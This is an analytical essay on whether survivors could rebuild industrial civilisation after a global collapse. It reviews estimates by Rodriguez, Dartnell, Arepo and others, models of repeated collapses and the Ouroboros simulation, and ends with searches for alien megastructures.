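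Luke Kemp, who studies extreme risks at Cambridge, covers more than 300 states in *Goliath's Curse* (Penguin Random House, 2025), a history of collapse from the earliest cities to modern Somalia. According to NDIAS's *EHUM Talk* (2023), the announcement of a lecture he gave, he thinks past collapses were usually good for most people. Peasants already knew how to feed themselves, and could keep more of their harvest once nobody taxed it. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be worse and last longer. He also admits, according to Peace Magazine's review, *Goliath's Curse* (2026), that 99.99 per cent of the people who lived in the millennia his book covers are missing from the historical record, so any claim about how most of them fared is uncertain.

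### How long earlier recoveries took

Archaeologists can estimate the size of ancient populations from radiocarbon dates, on the assumption that more people leave more datable remains. In 2024 Philip Riris and his colleagues combined 16 such studies, covering the last 30,000 years, and looked for periods when a region's population fell below its long-term trend. Most of these downturns lasted between 100 and 500 years, and the longest lasted about 2,000. Regions that had suffered more downturns recovered from them faster, so a civilisation with little recent experience of downturns might recover more slowly. But the study measured population rather than what people could make, and none of these societies was industrial.

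Another way to estimate the time needed is to add up how long each stage of development originally took. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder found that people in the Near East took about 2,000 years to go from their first attempts at farming to settled agriculture. Tobias Wand and Daniel Hoyer, who used the same historical database as Turchin and colleagues, found that societies in 23 regions typically took about 2,500 years to grow from simple farming communities into complex states. In today's richest countries, the share of workers on farms began to fall around 1500, so industrialisation took roughly another 500 years. The three stages add up to about 5,000 years.

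That total covers only the time people needed once they had started. It leaves out the 200,000 years or more before anyone farmed, and the time that complex states existed without industrialising. But copying technology is much faster than inventing it. China cut the share of its workers on farms from about 80 per cent to 25 per cent in 50 years by using technology that other countries had already developed. Survivors could copy too, but from ruins and books instead of trading partners.

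### How many people would be left

Luisa Rodriguez, who studied collapse with funding from the Forethought Foundation, expects survivors to have a "grace period" of one to ten years in which they could live on leftover food and supplies while they learned to farm, fish and hunt. Many would already know how to farm, since between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers. Even if a catastrophe killed 99.99 per cent of humanity and left 800,000 people, she thinks extinction would be fairly unlikely. She thinks it would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

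Her main reason is that the survivors would live in many separate groups, all of which would have to die out for humanity to go extinct. Suppose 8 million people lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that they all died out would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, which would not be true if the climate became too harsh for crops everywhere.

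Industry requires far more people than survival does. Rodriguez estimates that 100 to 1,000 people could repopulate the Earth, but if Henrich is right about Tasmania, isolated groups of that size would gradually lose their more difficult skills. Even simple products depend on many trades. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* describes how the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to build a toaster from raw materials, smelting ore and making plastic from oil, and produced one that worked for thirty seconds.

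The population could recover fairly quickly. If 99 per cent of people died, 80 million would remain, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC. If they increased by 1 per cent a year, they would number 8 billion again after about 460 years. Populations seldom grew that fast before modern medicine, but survivors who remembered to boil water, wash their hands and treat diarrhoea with sugar and salt would lose far fewer children than their ancestors did.

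### Whether enough fuel remains

The astronomer Fred Hoyle made the best-known argument against recovery in *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964; quoted in Today in Science History, *One-Shot Quotes*). "With coal gone, oil gone, high-grade metallic ores gone", he wrote, no species could make the long climb from primitive conditions to high technology, and he concluded that each planet gets only one chance. Hoyle was answering people who thought another species would take over if humans failed, but his argument applies equally to human survivors.

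Sixty years later, the coal is still there. Rodriguez points out that a single surface mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as Britain produced in 1850. The comparison overstates how easy the coal would be to use, because miners there rely on enormous machines and the coal makes poor coke for blast furnaces. But it is close to the surface, and there are large deposits of easily mined coal elsewhere, including in China and Russia.

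MacAskill worries that this may not last. In 2024 people burned about 8.77 billion tonnes of coal, more than in any earlier year, according to UCL Press' *The end of coal*. He thinks a population of 80 million would find it extremely hard to industrialise if the easily accessible coal ran out. In *William MacAskill*, a review of his book, Clover (2022) reports that MacAskill wants people to stop burning fossil fuels partly to leave some for survivors. He also suggested buying a coal mine and closing it. *Should we buy coal mines?* found that this would cost more than 500 million dollars for a typical large American mine, and that anyone who leased a mine on federal land without digging up the coal would lose the lease. A commenter there guessed that doubling the fossil fuel left in the ground would remove only about a twentieth of the risk that industry never returned, which would make fuel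 a small part of the problem.

Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, asked in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015) whether survivors could industrialise in the harder case where they have no coal at all. His answer, quoted in Gizmodo's *Could Post-Apocalyptic Humans Reboot Civilization Without Fossil Fuels?*, was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

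Electricity would be the easier part. Anyone who understands magnets and copper wire can attach a generator to a windmill or waterwheel, which medieval carpenters knew how to build. Rodriguez reports that researchers who did this with a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. That would cover all the energy used by one average European, about 40,000 kilowatt-hours a year, but the average American uses about 90,000. Solar panels would have to come much later, because they require silicon almost as pure as that in computer chips.

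Heat is harder to replace. Making steel, cement, glass or bricks requires high temperatures, and Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that it is hard to concentrate enough of the Sun's energy in one place, even with large arrays of mirrors. He would burn charcoal instead, as a large part of Brazil's steel industry does. Wood should be plentiful after a collapse, because forests would spread over abandoned farms within a decade or two.

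The historian Tony Wrigley estimated that replacing all the coal Britain used in 1850 would have taken about 48 million acres of woodland, more than the area of England and Wales. That was impossible for Britain, but the same area is only about half of one per cent of the world's present forests. A thinly populated world could therefore support an industrial society the size of early Victorian Britain on wood alone, if people could move such a bulky fuel to where they needed it. Such a society would have difficulty growing much larger without another source of heat.

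In a passage reprinted in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), Dartnell also asks whether anyone would have the chance to test wasteful early steam engines in a world without cheap coal. Newcomen's engine was worth running mainly at coal mines, so people who had to rediscover steam power might give up before it became efficient. But anyone who already understood generators could skip that stage and start with water power.

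Hoyle's argument applies less strongly to another species than to us, provided that species takes long enough to evolve. The coal at the North Antelope Rochelle mine comes from swamps that grew about 60 million years ago, after the dinosaurs had died out. If a small mammal's descendants took that long to evolve the ability to build industry, new coal might have formed by then.

### Metals and other materials

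Hoyle was mostly wrong about ores, because using a metal doesn't destroy it. Miners have dug up the best ores, but most of the iron and copper from them is now in buildings, vehicles and cables, so survivors near a ruined city would have more accessible metal than any Roman did. Dartnell says that even after 1,000 years of rust, the frame of a skyscraper would be a rich ore that people could smelt with seventeenth-century methods.

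Some other materials would be scarcer. People have already mined most of the easily reached volcanic sulphur, which is needed to make the acid used in fertiliser and batteries. Pyrite also contains sulphur and is common, but it is harder to process. Phosphorus for crops washes off fields into rivers and the sea, but survivors could fertilise with crushed bones at first, and large deposits of phosphate rock remain. Rubber grows only in the tropics, so most people would need long-distance trade to get it.

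Leftover machines could save more time than leftover metal. The first accurate metal screws took two or three centuries of gradual improvement, because a craftsman needs one good screw to cut another. Someone who found a lathe in an abandoned workshop could skip that process. One machinist in the 1980s started without a lathe and built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. During the Bosnian war, civilians made floating generators out of car alternators.

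### Crops and a changed climate

Survivors would have seeds that farmers had improved over thousands of years. Rodriguez thinks people would be farming again within years if the climate allowed it. The climate of the last ice age may not have allowed farming.

Rodriguez published her draft more than two years after she had stopped working on it, and warned that lasting stagnation now seemed somewhat more likely to her than the draft implied. Her biggest reason was probably extreme climate change. People might warm the planet so much that farming would be far harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

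MacAskill is less worried about warming. Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, quotes him as saying that warming of seven to ten degrees would do enormous harm in the tropics, but that "it's hard to see how even this could lead directly to civilisational collapse". But MacAskill and Rodriguez are considering different situations. A rich world can irrigate fields, breed new crops and ship grain from cooler regions. People rebuilding after a collapse could do much less of this, so a climate that would not destroy an industrial civilisation might still prevent survivors from starting another.

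The catastrophe could also destroy the crops. A commenter on Rodriguez's draft points out that wheat, rice and maize are all grasses, and that without them only the Andean civilisation, which grew potatoes, could have arisen. The commenter also suggests that a persistent disease might prevent people from living close together. Towns could then be too dangerous to build even if food were plentiful.

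### What people could learn from books and ruins

The world has about 2.6 million libraries. Rodriguez counts around 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably not be involved in a nuclear war. Books in dry places can last for centuries. Even a few basic ideas would give survivors a great advantage. Dartnell's favourite example is germ theory. The Romans could have made a simple microscope if anyone had told them how, and Dartnell made his own glass from sand, seashells and soda ash in a weekend on a beach.

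But useful knowledge can disappear even where people can still see its results. The Pantheon remained standing in the middle of Rome, yet builders mostly lost the use of concrete until the nineteenth century. The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described islanders in Vanuatu who forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and could no longer leave their island. Rodriguez replies that neither group had a modern library. Dartnell thinks existing libraries are less helpful than they seem, because their books explain current engineering methods to readers who can buy the parts. Survivors would need the intermediate steps that lead to those methods, as well as skills that people learn only by working beside someone who has them.

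The survivors would also know that flight, electricity and antibiotics are possible. David Manheim, a researcher who replied to MichaelA, considers this decisive, because he thinks earlier societies mainly lacked the idea that such progress could be made. Vinge had given the same reason for expecting a quick recovery. The argument is strong for the first few centuries. After several thousand years without industry, though, the books would have rotted unless people had kept copying them, and stories about flying machines might sound like myths. Survivors therefore have their best chance early on, because they would lose more knowledge the longer they were delayed.

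### Rodriguez's estimate

The philosopher Karim Jebari argued in a 2019 talk, summarised by MichaelA, that we have good reason to expect survivors to recover farming but not much reason to expect the same of industry. He pointed out that industry arose only once, although China and Bengal seemed to have most of the ingredients. Because the world was connected, that single origin is weaker evidence than he suggests, but it does make it very uncertain how long survivors would take to industrialise again.

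Rodriguez tried to estimate that time by treating industrialisation as a random event with the same chance of happening each year once people are farming. Her best guess is an average wait of 10,000 years, which gives a 90 per cent chance that industry appears between 500 and 30,000 years after farming begins. For a pessimistic case, she supposes that the Industrial Revolution would have come as early as it did in only a tenth of re-runs of history. The average wait is then about 90,000 years.

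She then estimates how much faster survivors would be than the first farmers. The table shows the factors, and a factor below 1 means a delay.

| What changes the pace | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 | 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 | 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 | 10 |
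| Hostility to technology | 0.9 | 1 |
| All of these multiplied together | 2.7 | 90 |

Dividing 10,000 years by these totals gives a recovery time of roughly 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years gives 1,000 to 33,000.

Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, such as property rights, honest government and the scientific method, and Rodriguez calls that part very speculative. Without it, survivors could progress anywhere from about half as fast as the first farmers to nine times as fast, and the slowest recovery would take about 165,000 years. Applying the same speed-up factor throughout such a long recovery is also odd. Some institutions have lasted for two or three thousand years, but we can't expect the twenty-first century's legal system to help people 30,000 years later. A few readers of her draft thought she was too pessimistic. One expected survivors to need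 about 100 years to reach the level of ancient Athens and another 100 to rebuild industry.

To turn times into odds, Rodriguez asks whether people would recover before a natural disaster, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, killed them all. Human species have existed for so long that the annual risk of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000. If recovery takes *T* years on average and has a constant chance of happening each year, the chance that it comes before extinction is

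1/(1 + *T*/870,000)

which closely matches her figures. She also gives results for an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, which is almost certainly too high.

| Assumption about recovery | Extinction risk 1 in 14,000 a year | Extinction risk 1 in 870,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| All of human history repeats at its old pace (about 300,000 years) | 4.5% | 74% |
| Farming returns quickly and industry takes as long as before (about 10,000 years) | 58% | 99% |
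| Best guess with the speed-up (100–3,700 years) | 81–99% | 99.6–99.99% |
| Pessimistic guess with the speed-up (1,000–33,000 years) | 32–93% | 97–99.9% |

Her summary puts the chance of recovery at 97 to 99.99 per cent. The lower figure is close to the result of a simple calculation: with an extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, people have about a 96 per cent chance of surviving for 33,000 years.

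### What the odds leave out

These high odds depend on counting only natural extinction as failure. Rodriguez assumes that industry has the same chance of returning every year, so survivors are certain to rebuild it eventually unless natural causes kill them all first. The calculation leaves out the possibility that people survive indefinitely but never industrialise, as well as extinction from human causes, such as weapons that outlast the states that made them.

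The speed of recovery therefore matters much less than even a small chance that recovery is impossible. A wait of 165,000 years would still leave an 84 per cent chance of recovering before a natural extinction. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the climate, the remaining fuel or some unforeseen obstacle would rule out industry for good, Rodriguez's estimate would fall from 97 per cent to about 87 per cent, no matter how long people waited.

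Optimists can point out that only one group of survivors has to rebuild industry, because others would then copy it, as the world copied Britain. Bad luck, poor government or the loss of a local library would not stop every group for ever. But having many groups would not help if they all faced the same obstacle. They would all fail if the whole planet were too hot for reliable harvests, or if industry could not grow without cheap coal and people had already burned it.

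Nobody has shown that any obstacle would permanently stop survivors from rebuilding industry. Metals remain in the ruins, charcoal can replace some coal, and parts of the planet would probably still be farmable even after severe warming. The commenter who discussed coal mines put the chance that industry would never return after a collapse at 5 per cent. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for *How Worlds Collapse*, seems right that an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but cannot be ruled out.

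Survivors who rebuilt industry would still have to get from steam engines to advanced computers before a singularity could happen. Our civilisation took about 250 years to do this, which is short compared with most of the delays discussed here. A small society running on charcoal might take much longer, because making chips requires very pure materials and many specialists.

### The values of a rebuilt world

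Survivors who blamed machines for the collapse might reject advanced technology on principle. Rodriguez doubts that this would last, because every group would have to keep refusing, and any group that gave in would gain an obvious advantage. She notes that 26 countries have banned genetically modified foods while others grow them. A worldwide ban would need surveillance and weapons that only an advanced society can build.

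Belfield thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate after recovery, since they might be much worse than today's. Jebari also asked in a talk how closely a rebuilt civilisation would resemble one that had never collapsed. Manheim tentatively thinks markets and some form of democracy would tend to return, because nobody has found clearly better alternatives after centuries of thought. MichaelA is less sure, because those systems first spread in a world where no country had modern technology, and they might not win if most of their rivals were dictatorships with working factories.

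Rebuilding might favour dictatorships. Manheim worries that central control could work better than open competition when people already know which technologies they want, because a planner with an old textbook does not need thousands of inventors to try different ideas. The first state to rebuild its factories this way might conquer the others before they caught up. No rival could then force it to build greater-than-human minds, and its rulers could decide to stop at the level of technology that had made them secure.

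## What repeated collapses do to the odds

A rebuilt civilisation could also fall, and so could the one after it. Someone who thinks the singularity is inevitable can accept any number of collapses if each new civilisation is like another roll of a die, because a person who keeps rolling will eventually roll a six.

The comparison works only if nothing ever stops the rolling and a six never becomes harder to roll.

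### When every try is alike

Suppose that each civilisation has a chance *s* of reaching a singularity and a chance *e* of ending in an absorbing state, which is one that people never leave once they enter it, such as extinction. Otherwise it collapses, survivors rebuild, and the next civilisation faces the same two chances. If *P* is the chance of ever reaching a singularity, then

*P* = *s* + (1 − *s* − *e*)*P*

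because a collapse puts people back where they started, with the chance *P* still ahead of them. Solving this gives

*P* = *s*/(*s* + *e*)

With *s* at 30 per cent and *e* at 5 per cent, *P* is about 86 per cent. A permanent halt to technological progress is also an absorbing state. If every civilisation has a further 5 per cent chance of such a halt, *e* rises to 10 per cent and *P* falls to 75 per cent. The table gives other cases and the average number of civilisations it takes to reach a singularity or an absorbing state.

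| Singularity (*s*) | Absorbing failure (*e*) | Collapse and restart | Average number of civilisations | Singularity at some point (*P*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 65% | 2.9 | 86% |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 2.5 | 75% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 29 | 86% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 10 | 50% |
| 30% | 0% | 70% | 3.3 | 100% |

Only the ratio of *s* to *e* affects the outcome. In the third row nearly every civilisation collapses, but the chance of a singularity is the same as in the first row, although it takes about ten times as long to arrive. The intuition about the die is right only in the last row, where *e* is zero and any chance of success, however small, is enough to make a singularity inevitable.

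In this model a collapse causes a delay but doesn't change the odds. People in the first row have an 86 per cent chance both before and after a collapse. Anyone who says that collapse would only delay the singularity is assuming something like this.

The value of *e* also has to include collapses from which nobody rebuilds. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people survive but that makes rebuilding permanently impossible. Rodriguez's lowest summary figure for recovery was 97 per cent. At that rate, 3 per cent of the collapses in the first row would be permanent, *e* would rise by about 2 percentage points and *P* would fall to 81 per cent. With a recovery rate of 87 per cent, *P* would be 69 per cent.

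### When each try is worse than the last

Now suppose that *s* starts at 30 per cent and halves with each collapse, to 15 per cent, 7.5 per cent and so on. There is no extinction and no permanent halt, and people can start again as often as they like. The chance that every civilisation fails is

0.7 × 0.85 × 0.925 × 0.9625 × ...

which settles at about 0.51. The chance of ever succeeding is therefore only about 49 per cent, and the first civilisation accounts for 30 of those 49 points. Once it has collapsed, the chance is down to 27 per cent. Adding a 5 per cent risk of extinction in every cycle makes little difference, lowering the 49 per cent to 47, because the later tries that extinction would prevent were worth so little anyway.

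There is a general rule for independent tries without absorbing failures: success is certain only if the chances add up to infinity or one of them is 1. To see why, write the chances as *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. The chance that the first *n* tries all fail is

(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)...(1 − *s*ₙ)

which is never more than exp(−(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + ... + *s*ₙ)), where exp is the exponential function. If the sum grows without limit, this falls to zero. If the sum stays finite and no single chance is 1, the product stays above zero for ever. In the halving example the chances add up to only 0.6. Bostrom's proviso, that the chance of breaking out of a cycle of collapses must not shrink too quickly, is the same condition, although he also counts extinction as a way out.

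Even when the rule guarantees success, the wait may be very long. Suppose the first civilisation has a 30 per cent chance, the second has half that chance, the third has a third of the first one's chance, the fourth a quarter, and so on. These chances add up to infinity, so the rule guarantees that one civilisation will eventually succeed. But the first hundred civilisations still have a 19 per cent chance of all failing, and the chance of at least one success reaches 99 per cent only after about two million civilisations. If each lasted 1,000 years, the Earth would probably become uninhabitable before then.

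The rule also requires the tries to be independent, and those of real civilisations would not quite be, since they would all face the same laws of physics. Someone might think there is an 80 per cent chance that each civilisation has a 30 per cent chance of success, and a 20 per cent chance that some barrier makes superhuman minds impossible to build. The chance of ever succeeding then cannot exceed 80 per cent, however many civilisations try. After ten failures in a row, this person should be about 90 per cent sure that the barrier exists. A long run of failures would therefore be a reason to stop expecting success.

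### How later civilisations would differ

People would start from a different position after each collapse. They would have less fuel and perhaps a damaged climate, but they might have old books and a greater fear of whatever destroyed the previous civilisation. A writer who posts as Arepo on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, has tried to work out the combined effect.

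*An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) has seven states: extinction, preindustrial society, industrial society, our own "time of perils", later times of perils, settlements on more than one world, and settlements around more than one star. In a time of perils, people have weapons that could bring down civilisation but no self-sustaining settlement on another world. Ours began with nuclear weapons in 1945. The user enters the chance of moving from each state to each of the others, and a calculator works out how likely people are to eventually settle around more than one star.

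A civilisation could reach the stars without a singularity, and vice versa. But a rebuilt civilisation would probably have to survive a time of perils to achieve either, so the odds of both depend on many of the same factors.

Arepo treats later times of perils separately from ours for three reasons. A new civilisation would have to go through its time of perils from the start, including its own version of the Cuban missile crisis, whereas we have already survived about 80 years of ours. It would also have little or no fossil fuel. But it would have at least one earlier catastrophe and one earlier civilisation's technology to learn from.

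The table shows the chance of reaching the stars under four sets of guesses from Arepo's later post, *two tools for rethinking existential risk*. The first comes from the simple calculator and the others from a more detailed one with about 65 settings. David Denkenberger, who supplied the last set, co-founded an organisation that studies how to feed people after global disasters.

| Whose guesses | From today | After a fall to preindustrial technology | After a fall to early industrial technology |
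|---|---|---|---|
| Arepo, early estimate | 52% | 23% | 27% |
| Arepo, pessimistic | 38% | 22% | 25% |
| Arepo, optimistic | 70% | 59% | 69% |
| Denkenberger | 62% | 45% | 57% |

A fall to preindustrial technology removes between a sixth and a little more than half of the chance. None of these people thinks a collapse would be harmless or almost as bad as extinction. Arepo warns that the inputs are guesses and that nobody should take a single output too seriously. The calculators also don't separate advanced AI from other dangers, which is a large omission for anyone applying the results to a singularity.

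### Whether resources run down each time

Arepo became much more pessimistic in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (2025). Each civilisation uses the resources that are easiest to reach, so the next one has to work harder for the same progress and spends longer in its time of perils. The chance that civilisation number *k* gets through is

(1 − *h*)^(*N* × *f*^(*k*−1))

where *h* is the yearly risk of collapse, *N* is the length of the time of perils at our own pace, and *f* is what Arepo calls friction, the factor by which that period lengthens after each collapse.

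In one of Arepo's middle cases, the yearly risk is 0.3 per cent and the time of perils lasts 155 years. We have 75 of those years left, so our chance of getting through is about 80 per cent. If friction is 4, the next civilisation needs 620 years and has a 16 per cent chance. The one after that needs 2,480 years and has a less than 0.1 per cent chance. If friction is 1.4, those chances are 52 and 39 per cent.

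Arepo concludes that the chance of success could shrink to effectively nothing "even given arbitrarily many chances to rebuild". Whenever friction is above 1, the chances in this formula fall fast enough for their sum to be finite, so success is never certain. But how likely it is depends on how far above 1 friction is. Assuming no extinction, the chance of ever succeeding after one collapse is about 16 per cent if friction is 4 and about 84 per cent if it is 1.4. Arepo says friction is extremely hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude, so we cannot use the formula to work out which of these figures is closer to the truth.

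The odds also improve if the goal is a singularity and greater-than-human minds are easier to build than starships. If our civilisation takes 105 years, from 1945 to the experts' median date of 2050, a successor with friction of 4 would need 420 years. At the same yearly risk, its chance of success would be 28 per cent instead of 16.

Arepo's case for high friction rests on the loss of scattered materials as well as burned fuel. Used phosphorus and copper end up spread too thinly to be worth collecting, and recycling loses some metal each time. At a loss of 5 per cent per round, about half the metal is gone after 13 rounds, which could take little more than a century in a society that depended on scrap. Scarcity may also reinforce itself by slowing development, because a civilisation that develops more slowly spends longer consuming resources at a high rate.

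Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested that salvage could make development as easy for later civilisations as it was for us. Arepo replies that salvage is a single windfall and that most of the metal would corrode away within perhaps 500 years. The claim about corrosion is doubtful. The passage Arepo cites from Alan Weisman's *The World Without Us* describes aluminium dishwasher parts and steel pans still lying among the trees after 500 years, and Dartnell expects the frames of skyscrapers to be useful ore after 1,000 years. The claim that salvage is a single windfall is more convincing, because a tenth civilisation could not rely on scrap from the first.

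Arepo had compared resources to apples on a very tall tree. Each civilisation strips the lower branches, so the next needs longer ladders. In the comments, Michael Dickens raised the deeper objection that the parable describes the difficulty of rebuilding, and that people who have rebuilt the ladders are fine again. Arepo accepted this as a criticism of the parable but not of the argument.

The distinction matters because a slow climb back to industry is not very dangerous, as people with windmills and hand tools can't bring down a global civilisation. Scarcity seriously lowers the odds only if it also slows progress after people have acquired weapons that can. It might, since advanced computers and the power stations to run them need a lot of energy and many rare materials. But Arepo assumes this extra delay without measuring it.

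Scarcity could also change the yearly risk. Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, suggested that a society with few non-renewable resources would have to live more sustainably and so might be less likely to collapse. Guthmann added that collapse could become more likely if old nuclear weapons still worked while the new civilisation was developing.

Knowledge is the main reason to think a second try might go better than the first. Vinge imagined a world of repeated disasters in which the most important people were archaeologists and "software dumpster divers", who recover lost programs. If recovered knowledge raised the second civilisation's chance to 40 per cent, and the chance halved with each civilisation after that, the chance of a singularity after one collapse would be 61 per cent instead of 27. But a third civilisation might learn little more from two sets of ruins than from one, as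 Arepo notes, and every civilisation uses up more fuel. Over many cycles, the losses would probably outweigh the gains unless people learned to live on renewable resources.

### Blanco and colleagues' simulation

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated cycles of collapse and recovery over 1,000 years. They mainly wanted to know how often a civilisation would be active enough for distant astronomers to detect it. They follow two quantities, technology *T*, which starts at 1, and a stock of resources *R*. In each year that a civilisation is active,

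*T* rises by *g*

*R* falls by *d*

where *g* and *d* are constants. The civilisation collapses when its resources run out, or when a random disaster strikes, which has a fixed chance of happening each year. Technology then falls to a fraction *c* of its previous level and resources fall to zero. After a dormant period, resources return to a fraction *q* of their original level and growth resumes.

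Blanco and colleagues applied these rules to ten imagined futures for the Earth and ran each one 200 times with slightly different values. The futures and their rates of technological growth come from an earlier study, *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024). In that study, three futures are stable without growth and two have collapsed into a stable state, so five of the ten would count as permanent halts if they lasted. But in the simulation, every collapse leads to a recovery.

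The main result is the duty cycle, the share of time that a civilisation is active. The table gives it for seven of the ten futures.

| Future | Kind of society | Duty cycle | Average number of collapses in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | Equal and stable, with plentiful resources | 1.00 | 0 |
| Out of Eden | In harmony with nature and machines | 1.00 | 0 |
| Transhumanism | Merged with its technology | 0.99 | None in about two-thirds of runs |
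| Deus Ex Machina | Expanding aggressively through technology | 0.91 | 1.5 |
| Ouroboros | Growing, collapsing and growing again | 0.87 | 2 |
| Restoration | Rebuilding after an earlier collapse | 0.57 | 7.5 |
| Living with the Land | Low-impact, with scarce resources | 0.38 | 6.6 |

The other three also collapsed in every run. One of them, an authoritarian state called Big Brother is Watching, did so nearly ten times on average.

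Blanco and colleagues then changed one setting at a time. How fast a society uses up resources and what fraction it recovers after a collapse made the most difference in every society except Sword of Damocles, an advanced but dangerous one in which random disasters cause most of the collapses. Often, a small change near a critical value could turn a mostly dormant society into a mostly active one.

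These results depend on assumptions, as Blanco and colleagues acknowledge. They used each society's form of government to choose how deep each collapse would be, how long it would last and how much would return, and they write that the values are "not based on empirical observation". For example, they assume that a dictatorship recovers faster than an oligarchy. Vinge gave the underlying reason for such guesswork in 2007, when he said that our experience is "perilously narrow" because we have only one history to observe.

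The duty cycle is also a poor guide to the chance of a singularity. The Golden Age is active all the time, but its technology rises only from 1 to 1.1 in 1,000 years. Blanco and colleagues leave out the emergence of intelligence beyond biology, so none of their runs could end in a singularity.

### Ouroboros after the first thousand years

The Ouroboros scenario shows most clearly how high technology would climb if the cycles continued, because it has no random disasters. The figures below are not in the paper. They come from applying its equations by hand to the baseline values for Ouroboros and continuing past year 1,000.

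Ouroboros starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it grows for about 615 years. Technology gains 0.0015 a year and reaches 1.92. The collapse leaves 60 per cent of that, or 1.15. After 70 dormant years, 35 per cent of the original resources return. These 280 units last about 215 years, during which technology gains 0.32 and reaches a second peak of 1.48. Every later cycle adds the same 0.32 and then loses 40 per cent of the total.

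| Peak | Year | Technology at the peak | Technology after the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 615 | 1.92 | 1.15 |
| Second | 901 | 1.48 | 0.89 |
| Third | 1186 | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| Fourth | 1472 | 1.05 | 0.63 |
| Fifth | 1757 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Long run | – | 0.81 | 0.48 |

The peaks settle where the loss in each collapse equals the gain in each recovery, at 0.32/(1 − 0.6), or about 0.81. That is below the level of 1 at which the simulation began. People survive and rebuild after every collapse, with no limit on the number of tries, but no later civilisation comes as close to a singularity as the first. If a singularity needed a technology level of 2, it would never happen.

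Blanco and colleagues say that Ouroboros stabilises itself while keeping robust levels of technology. Its activity does become regular, but its technology ends at about 0.93 even within their window. They also found that the share of technology surviving a collapse had a negligible effect on their results, so they left it out of their tests. That makes sense for a study of activity, because resources in their equations do not depend on technology. But the share is one of the most important numbers for the height of the peaks. If 68 per cent of technology survived each collapse instead of 60, the peaks would settle at about the starting level, and at 83 per cent they would stay near 1.92.

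The ceiling also depends on recovery being the same after every collapse. If each collapse returned 35 per cent of the previous stock instead of the original one, the third peak would be down to about 1.00, and later peaks would approach zero. If better technology opened up new resources, such as fusion power or metals from asteroids, the peaks could rise instead. Blanco and colleagues list the missing link between technology and resources as a limitation of their work.

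The assumption of linear growth matters even more, and they call it a significant simplification. In reality, technology can speed up its own growth, and if it grew by a constant percentage, there would usually be no ceiling. With the other Ouroboros values unchanged, growth above about 0.24 per cent a year would more than make up for each collapse, so every peak would be higher than the last. With slower growth, the peaks would shrink towards zero. Industrial societies have grown much faster than 0.24 per cent a year and preindustrial ones mostly slower, so the outcome would depend on what share of each recovery had working industry.

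Bostrom doubts that cycles could last because he thinks they would need a "carefully calibrated" mechanism. He is right if technology grows by a percentage, since the peaks then stay level only if growth exactly balances the losses. But if growth is linear, losing any fixed share of technology in each collapse produces a ceiling, so no calibration is needed. Civilisation could then keep rising and collapsing, without reaching a singularity, for as long as the Earth remained habitable.

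## What the absence of visible aliens implies

If intelligent life has arisen on other planets, each of those planets is a separate test of whether intelligence leads to a singularity. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars and is about 10 billion years old, so some civilisations could have begun billions of years before ours. If intelligence regularly leads to a singularity, and singularities lead to expansion through space or to engineering on the scale of stars, astronomers should see signs of it, but they have found none. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues "Where are they?" in 1950, and people now call the puzzle the Fermi paradox.

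Distance does not explain why we see no aliens. Ivliev (2026) calculates in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that a probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to that speed takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a large power station produces in half a day. If each probe could build two or three more from local materials, there could be millions of them within a few million years.

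### What astronomers have searched for

A civilisation that used much of a star's energy would have to release it as heat. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for the infrared glow of this heat. Astronomers call a swarm of energy collectors around a star a Dyson sphere. Project Hephaistos searched about 5 million stars and in 2024 reported seven candidates. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, pointed the James Webb Space Telescope at two of them and found that the extra infrared light came from distant galaxies almost directly behind the stars. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reports that Andrew Blain had already estimated that such dusty galaxies are common enough to explain all seven.

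Other astronomers have looked for galaxies full of such swarms. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, modelled the stars, gas and dust of 129 nearby galaxies and found no unexplained heat. They conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies contain swarms that capture a quarter of the starlight. An earlier survey of about 100,000 galaxies could have detected only civilisations that captured more than half of their galaxy's starlight.

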